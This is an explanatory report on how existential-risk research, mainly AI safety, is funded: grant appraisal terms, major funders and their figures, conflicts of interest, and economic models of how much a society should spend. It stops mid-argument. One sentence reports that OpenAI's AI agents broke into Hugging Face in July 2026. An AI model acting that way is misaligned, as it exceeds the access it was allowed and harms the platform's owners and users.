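# How much money existential-risk research should get, and how requests from its organisations are appraised

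## What has to be decided when money is sought for existential-risk research?

Existential-risk research is the study of how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, and how to prevent this. It covers dangers including advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Small nonprofits and university centres do much of the work, and most of them depend on grants. Funders therefore have to decide how much money the field should get and which organisations should get it.

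The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term an early definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and called a risk existential only if it is both global and terminal. Such a risk threatens either to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. A disaster can therefore be existential even if people survive it, provided that they never recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not be existential, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

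Philosophers still dispute the exact boundaries of existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, which differ, for example, over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability). These boundaries matter to funders too. Knowing how to grow food under a darkened sky would save lives after a nuclear war, but it lowers existential risk only if the famine might otherwise have permanently ruined civilisation.

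### What the organisations do

Technical research on AI is the best-known part of the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute, did much to establish it. MIRI argues, as quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), that if an AI system's assigned objectives leave out part of what people want, the system will probably acquire incentives that conflict catastrophically with what they want. MIRI concludes that researchers should work early on aligning such systems with human interests.

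Other groups study policy, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which analyses how governments and companies might handle AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters who make predictions about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk.

Training is a separate line of work. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) runs full-time research fellowships of 10 to 12 weeks. Alexander Berger reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that MATS has trained hundreds of people and that over 80 percent of them have gone on to work in AI safety and security. Berger heads Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

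Some organisations in the field work on risks other than AI. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) looks for ways to feed everyone after a catastrophe breaks the global food system, and tries to get governments and companies to adopt them. It released sixteen papers in a year, according to *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025). A few university centres, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, study all the existential risks.

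### The budget and the grant

When one of these groups asks for money, the funder faces two decisions. The first is how much a foundation, a government or a society should spend on reducing existential risk overall. That depends on how large the danger is, how far money can reduce it, and what else the money could do. Shulman and Thornley address this decision in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, arguing that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If their argument is right, it supports government spending in general but gives no reason to prefer one institute over another.

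The other decision is whether a given organisation should get the sum it asks for. The funder has to look at its plan, the people who would carry it out, its accounts, and what other donors are likely to do.

A funder can set aside money for existential risk and reject a particular request for it without contradicting itself. Suppose a foundation decides that existential risk deserves $50 million of its money this year, and the Harbour Institute, which studies engineered pandemics, asks for $2 million. The foundation's staff estimate that each dollar given to Harbour would reduce risk half as much as a dollar given to the other applicants, who can use the whole $50 million. They reject Harbour's request because the $2 million would have to come from the other applicants' projects. The foundation still spends $50 million on existential risk.

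A donor who thinks the field already has too much money can also back an outstanding team without contradiction, if the grant replaces one to a weaker team.

Funders sometimes judge a cause important but decline to support a particular organisation working on it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. A reader objected that even a relatively small reduction in existential risk would do more good than the most efficient charity for people alive today. Karnofsky accepted this as literally stated, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. Two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky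 (2012) called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" but again declined to recommend the institute, because of its arguments and its record as an organisation.

### The terms of the calculation

Both decisions use the same handful of terms, and the Harbour example can carry most of them.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. Suppose that Harbour's project has one chance in 1,000 of lowering existential risk by a full percentage point, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected effect is a reduction of a thousandth of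 a percentage point, or a tenth of a basis point. People in the field use basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, to measure such small amounts.

Cost-effectiveness is the good achieved per unit of money. Harbour wants $2 million to reduce existential risk by a tenth of a basis point, or $20 million per basis point. The other applicants want $10 million per basis point, so they are twice as cost-effective.

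These figures describe what the next grant would do, and an organisation's record can mislead on that. Its average return is everything it has achieved divided by everything it has spent, while its marginal return is what the next dollar would achieve. If Harbour employs twelve researchers on $3 million a year, the average cost of a researcher is $250,000. If the new $2 million would add only four, because the institute would also need a second laboratory, the marginal cost is $500,000. An organisation may also lack something other than money. GiveWell judged that Smile Train, a surgery charity, was short of skilled surgeons rather than funds. Past and future dollars differ in the same way across whole fields. Berger observed that the first dollars into a neglected field can go especially far, which is a reason to expect less from later ones.

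The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. If, say, half of the MATS scholars who went into AI safety would have done so anyway, the fellowships account for about 40 new people in every 100 scholars rather than 80. The counterfactual also depends on other funders. If a second foundation would otherwise pay Harbour's $2 million, a grant from the first adds nothing to Harbour's work, and its real effect is whatever the second foundation does with the money it saves.

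A funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. In the invented case the bar is $10 million per basis point, and Harbour does not meet it. Real bars are most explicit in global health. In May 2026 GiveWell set its bar at six times the cost-effectiveness of giving cash to people in poverty in low-income countries (GiveWell 2026). Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* puts the funder's bar in that area at roughly one year of healthy life for every $50. The same page works through a $350,000 grant for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, national authorities would have to use it, and its use would have to reduce the lead on the market. Staff estimated the probability of each step, multiplied the probabilities, and arrived at about 23,000 years of healthy life at about $15 each, which comfortably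 clears the bar.

A funder's bar falls when it has more to give, because it can go further down its list of projects, and rises when it discovers better projects. The alternatives set the bar, though people easily confuse it with the worth of the benefit itself. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), an essay written some years before it was posted, illustrates the difference with headphones. NunoSempere, a forecaster, valued good headphones at $6,000 or more but saw no reason to pay that, since excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, reducing existential risk by a basis point may be worth far more than $20 million, but $20 million is still a bad price if another team can achieve the same reduction for $10 million.

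Room for more funding is the extra money an organisation could use effectively, on top of what it already expects to receive. An institute that could use $5 million effectively next year and expects $4.5 million has room for $500,000, however much it requests. Money is used effectively if the good it does per dollar meets the bar. GiveWell (2021) imagined a year with three opportunities: two malaria programmes that need $5 million each, and a cash-transfer programme that could spend $20 million. The malaria programmes do eight times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. If the bar is eight times cash, the room for more funding is $10 million, although the three programmes together could spend $30 million.

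### Why nobody can count the results

It is hard to tell whether existential-risk research has worked, because success means that a disaster does not happen. If a century passes without a catastrophe, the research may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. The effect of bed nets is easier to measure, because a charity can count the nets it distributes and researchers can compare deaths in places with and without them.

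Surviving a century would be only weak evidence that existential-risk research had worked. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year and good research would halve it. Humanity would have about an 82 percent chance of getting through the next hundred years without the research, and about a 90 percent chance with it. Because survival was likely either way, someone looking back after a safe century should raise the odds that the research worked by only a tenth. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence that the research had failed, but there might be nobody left to use that evidence.

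Bostrom also argued that people learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from an event that permits no second try. Asteroids are a partial exception, because past impacts give a rough frequency. Bostrom estimated that a body at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every half a million years. There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

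Randomised trials would require several copies of the world with a different strategy in each, as NunoSempere notes, so evaluators can only measure intermediate results such as research papers, laws and people trained. Some of these allow decent comparisons. For example, an evaluator could check whether applicants whom a fellowship barely accepted did better than those it barely rejected, pooling several years to get enough people. But somebody still has to judge how many good papers are worth one law, and how much either lowers the risk.

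Policy work is also hard to appraise. According to *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, results can take years, several groups usually push for the same measure, and there is no clean way to divide the credit among them. The essay also notes that reasonable people disagree on whether slowing AI development would do good on balance. In that case, even a perfect record of laws passed would not show whether the grant had helped or harmed. The essay still argues that usable proxies exist and that the difficulty does not excuse funders from monitoring.

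Research may also produce benefits late, or never. Coefficient Giving sees the freedom to back work that may take decades to show results as one of a philanthropist's advantages, and reports that many of the science projects it funds finish without materially advancing their fields. ALLFED's work is an extreme case of delay. Its plans for feeding people would show their full worth only in a global catastrophe, and then, according to NunoSempere, only if somebody listens and somebody else puts the ideas into practice. For decades, the research may look the same whether it is excellent or useless. The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* argues that some dangers from AI may appear only in the future, so donors have little feedback now on which strategies are effective.

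People disagree about how much this should count against the field. In the 2010 exchange, Karnofsky argued that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term are more accountable, more open to reality checks and more likely to succeed. Fifteen years later, Berger thought that the enormous potential upside of grants against global catastrophic risks can more than make up for the lack of learning along the way. Berger's argument is a good reason to accept weak feedback across a whole budget, but it helps less with a single request, because a funder without feedback has trouble telling which applicants offer that upside.

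## How much money does the research receive, and who gives it?

AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, receives most of the money that donors give to existential-risk research, with biosecurity a distant second. Private funders gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026.

### Growth since 2010

The field began with little money. After interviewing the Singularity Institute's staff, Karnofsky noted that it spent about $500,000 a year around 2010. Its best-paid employee earned about $80,000. Its income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from one investor, Peter Thiel.

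The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI had reached about $50 million by 2020. The hundredfold difference from the earlier figure overstates the growth, because the earlier figure covers a single institute and this one covers many organisations.

In February 2022 a new and much larger donor, the FTX Future Fund, announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, largely to protect humanity's long-term future. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million. FTX collapsed in November, the fund's team resigned, and many grantees never received the money they had been promised. Others risked having to return money they had already spent, because the managers of the bankruptcy could try to recover it for FTX's customers. A jury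 later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had also been an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the growth since then. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

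Single grants have grown too. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than three times what the whole field spent in 2020. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

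The funder says it is moving quickly mainly because its leaders think that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because they want organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Good Ventures is eager to give faster, and Coefficient is preparing for still larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

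### The funders of AI safety

The fullest current list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Who or what stands behind it | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
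| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, not seeking donations | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
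| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | Various donors | 1 | 4 |
| **Sum of the rows** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The 2026 column mixes money already granted with plans and guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that also covers the nonprofit's other interests, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work on AI's risks, but by November it had not published a list of the grants.

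These entries are weak, but even if the OpenAI Foundation gave only $130 million, and Longview and Macroscopic gave no more than in 2025, the total would be about $1.5 billion, well over twice the 2025 figure. Coefficient's row could be too low, because Manifund took the $1 billion from a statement about all catastrophic risks, and Coefficient now expects to commit more than that to AI safety alone.

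### Why the totals disagree

Totals for this funding depend on whether they count commitments or payments. A commitment is a promise of money, often over several years. Coefficient's commitments for 2026 include the $70 million for Redwood, though the laboratory will spend it over two years. The gap is wider at the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. A total of commitments therefore shows how fast funders are making decisions, but exceeds what researchers have received so far.

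Many grants also appear on public lists late or never. In the autumn of 2026, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million for the year in the two funds that Manifund counts, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The $160 million for Resolution was missing. Anyone relying on the database would have concluded that the largest funder in the field was cutting back.

Some funders publish almost nothing, so compilers have to guess how much they give. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of past grants, fills the gaps with best guesses and relies mostly on AI to label each grant's cause. Its estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026 is $25 million, while the bulletin's, based on private communications, is $40 million.

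The total also depends on what is counted. Coefficient's own figure for 2025, $351 million, covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund's figure for Coefficient that year is $409 million, which includes everything in two of Coefficient's funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. A broader definition would include Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme that the Ford and MacArthur foundations and eight others launched in October 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes the programme as funding work on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. Including it would add about $100 million a year, most of it for problems not usually regarded as existential.

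The same dollar can be counted twice when a funder gives to an organisation that makes its own grants. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, passed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons. Manifund judges that such overlaps don't substantially change the overall numbers, and the cases it names are small compared with $1.85 billion.

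### Governments and AI companies

None of these sums includes public money. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safe. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the dangers of advanced models. Britain appears to have committed the most of the three. These are launch funds and single contracts, so they cannot simply be added to annual philanthropic giving.

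Governments also pay for outside research. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million to distribute, though part comes from companies and foundations. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI.

Money does not solve every problem for a public body. In an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's Alexander Berger said that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff. He thinks philanthropy should build up expertise that regulators can later hire.

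The AI companies may spend more on safety than all the foundations together, or much less. They do not publish comparable figures, and it is not obvious which work they should count as safety spending. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work serves both the public and the business. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce the risk of disaster and also makes a better product.

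In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later.

Companies' contributions to outside research are easier to see. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human experts, offered $5 million. A fund that the leading laboratories' joint body set up in 2023 with just over $10 million appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

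The companies can clearly afford to pay. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. That is nearly 60 times what all the funders in the table expect to give to AI safety in the year.

### Biosecurity, nuclear war and other risks

Biosecurity funding has grown at about the same pace as AI safety funding, from a lower base. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

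Other donors also fund biosecurity, but it is often unclear how much of their money concerns existential risk. The MacArthur Foundation awarded $100 million to Sentinel, a project for detecting outbreaks, according to a December 2025 Coefficient Giving newsletter. Such disease surveillance would help against an engineered pandemic, but also against ordinary epidemics, which are far more common. Counting the whole grant as existential-risk money would more than double the 2025 figure for biosecurity, but excluding it would ignore a system that might matter in the worst case.

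Private funding for nuclear security has fallen. It was a little under $50 million a year in the late 2010s, but in 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private donor, announced that it would leave the field. Longview runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy but does not publish its size.

Governments provide most of the money for work on asteroid risk. NASA spent about $325 million on DART, a spacecraft it crashed into a small asteroid in 2022 to change the asteroid's orbit. That test cost more than six times the 2020 estimate of spending on all work on catastrophic AI risk.

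Donors who consider every existential risk now mostly fund work on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's survival in general, recommended about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. Groups working on other global catastrophes received about $160,000 in total.

### A few donors

Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 money in Manifund's table. Its expected share for 2026 is 54 percent, or about two thirds when combined with the OpenAI Foundation's. The drop in Coefficient's share is weak evidence that its influence is falling, because its giving is expected to more than double.

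Most of Coefficient's AI money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. By November 2025 outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice, but The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* reports that most of this money went to global health. Moskovitz also provided $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $34 million. An organisation that approaches both Coefficient and this fund may therefore be asking the same person for money.

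The couple could keep funding this work for some time. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and at that rate the combined $21 billion would last about ten years even without investment returns. The greater risk is that the couple might decide to stop funding AI safety, because no other existing funder could replace them soon.

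### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

The next large donors will probably get their wealth from the companies whose products worry existential-risk researchers. The OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI in March 2026, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Observer (2026), so its wealth rises and falls with the company's value. It gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley. For 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion across health, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience.

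Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth from the company. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It was worth about $38 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

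Such sums can also shrink quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion to as little as $1.1 trillion in the weeks before the listing. On the first day of trading the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, which added about $19 billion to the founders' pledge on paper. According to Dagens PS, the shares had fallen below the offer price by the following Tuesday, which erased that gain.

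Anthropic's employees may add a great deal. About half of them take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they promise to charity. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that, by the company's own count, roughly 20 percent of its shares will serve the public good. At the offer price, those shares would be worth around $300 billion. Dagens PS cites a much lower estimate of $156 billion for pledges by the company and its staff.

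Little of this money is available yet, and nobody has reserved it for existential risk. The founders can withdraw their pledges, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. When Anthropic announced its new Public Benefit Fund, stockholders still had to approve the 5 percent of the company's shares meant for it. Anthropic gives AI's effect on workers as an example of what the fund might address.

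Berger's projection needs the same caution. Berger told Smith that American philanthropy would gain around $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, if new donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. The figure rests on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the AI listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. The projection covers every cause, from malaria to the arts, and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list in 2026. Anthropic has done so, but OpenAI may not follow until 2027 or later. Still, even one dollar in twenty would give existential-risk work $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's total for 2026.

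Some observers think this dependence threatens the independence of the research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood, which runs on grants from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Coefficient's money still comes mainly from a fortune that Moskovitz made at Facebook, so the example fits the future better than the present. But if Anthropic's staff become major donors, a fall in AI shares could cut the budgets of AI companies' critics just when investors are pressing those companies to spend less on safety.

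### Conflicts of interest

Moskovitz and Tuna have already faced this problem. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, which gave them no stake in the company. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. The couple moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to charity. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

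Coefficient and Good Ventures sometimes invest in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity, when they think a company can reduce risk. They have since adopted a general rule, announced on 22 October 2026, that by default they will donate all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to the charity's own account, which Manifund cites.

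The rule is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy grants free of any financial interest in the companies the policy would affect. For example, Coefficient might hold shares in a firm that tests AI models and also pay a think tank to campaign for compulsory testing. If the campaign succeeded, the shares would rise, and opponents could accuse Coefficient of funding the campaign for profit. Under the rule, that profit would go towards bed nets.

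Coefficient may still have a slight interest in how the donated shares perform, because it also gives the malaria charity cash. If the shares did very well, Coefficient could reduce its own grants to the charity and spend the money elsewhere, but that is a much weaker motive than owning the shares would be.

The rule does not cover personal ties or future donors. Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Smith says Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient and are likely to give through it, though Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A funder that hopes to advise Anthropic's staff has some reason not to offend them, whatever shares it holds. The press that might examine such ties is not fully independent either. Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses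 that Coefficient is its main funder.

Public bodies face a similar difficulty. The UK institute tests models from companies that help pay for its Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Astralis, which funds AI safety mainly in Europe and Asia, has the strictest policy on donations. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funding. It hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit.

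## How much should a society spend on reducing existential risk?

A few wealthy donors now largely determine how much money existential-risk research receives. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much a society should spend, starting from what people would pay to avoid dying. Their answers range from nothing to most of a country's consumption, largely because nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

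### The price of a small risk of death

Governments already weigh money against lives when they regulate roads and air pollution. US agencies study how much people pay for slightly more safety, for example by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies generally set it at $10 million or more.

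Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that at $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to escape a 1 percent risk of death. If everyone in the United States faced that risk, the total would exceed the country's annual output, which is about $85,000 per person. People could spread the payment over time, though. If the danger lay within the next two decades, removing it completely would be worth about 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year.

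Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during a pandemic with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones uses the comparison to show that societies make large sacrifices to avoid deaths, not to argue that Americans gave up the right amount. Richard Posner, in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in a 2007 article, had already taken this approach, using the value of life to argue that people should pay a lot to avoid extinction.

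### Jones's model

Money rarely removes a risk completely, so Jones built a model that allows for this. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years AI may kill everyone, and the more people have spent on safety, the less likely this is. They have found the best budget when another dollar of safety would add exactly as much to their expected well-being as another dollar of consumption. In symbols:

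s / (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk with respect to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption.

The elasticity measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. Jones considers an elasticity of at least 0.01 plausible. At 0.01, spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, so doubling the budget would cut a risk of 1 percent to only about 0.993 percent.

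Jones takes 1 percent as a reasonable benchmark for the risk, meaning the probability of extinction, over the next two decades. The median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, although forecasters disagree widely.

The value of remaining life is the value of a statistical life, counted in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three factors gives

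0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

This quick estimate treats the elasticity as fixed, but in practice the next dollar usually does less than the last. For the full model Jones therefore assumes a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the largest fraction of it that spending can remove. N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1 percent and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent.

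With these values, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this result.

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
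| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Better research does not always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove four fifths of the removable risk, the best level of spending falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because people can buy most of the available safety for less.

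The best amount to spend can also be zero. This happens when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption, for example if safety spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline case, or if the risk started at 0.1 percent.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending over almost its whole possible range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best level was zero in only 13 percent of the simulations.

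The average of the best budgets from ten million simulations isn't necessarily the best single budget, because a society has to choose one before it knows which simulation resembles the real world.

### A problem with the ten-year period

The baseline result also fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years costs more than a year and a half of output, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

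The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. A remaining life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods. If 18 replaces 180, the best spending in the baseline case is zero, and the quick estimate falls from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent a year for ten years. Many more of the simulations would also give zero.

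Even with a lower value of life, a risk above 1 percent can justify large spending. The best budget depends on the starting risk and the value of life only through their product, so a risk ten times larger offsets a value ten times smaller. With that smaller value and Jones's other assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. Those two risks are the median answers from the survey of AI researchers.

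The answer still depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones assumes rather than measures. No data show that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The spending could be far more effective than that, since the first few billion dollars might pay for a decisive discovery, or it could have almost no effect.

### A cost-benefit test for a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley list specific measures that the US government could fund and ask whether these would pass the test that the government applies to safety regulations.

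They begin with the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. This is broader than an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might recover. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the risks over the next hundred years at 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves about a 17 percent chance of at least one.

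A constant risk that adds up to 17 percent over a century is about 1.85 percent per decade. The world's population will stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed five billion would kill at least five people in nine. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is then 5/9 of 1.85 percent, or just over 1 percent. After subtracting people who will die of other causes first, Shulman and Thornley arrive at about 1 percent, which they say is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They acknowledge that the danger may be lower this decade than later in the century, especially from AI.

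Their measures would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of the money would go to pandemic defence. Extending the Biden administration's plan for vaccines, protective equipment and similar measures would cost about $176 billion, and a network to detect new pathogens in rivers and wastewater would cost $122 billion. Reducing nuclear risk would cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety and governance would cost up to another $10 billion.

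They then assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In other words, if there were a thousand worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The rest is arithmetic:

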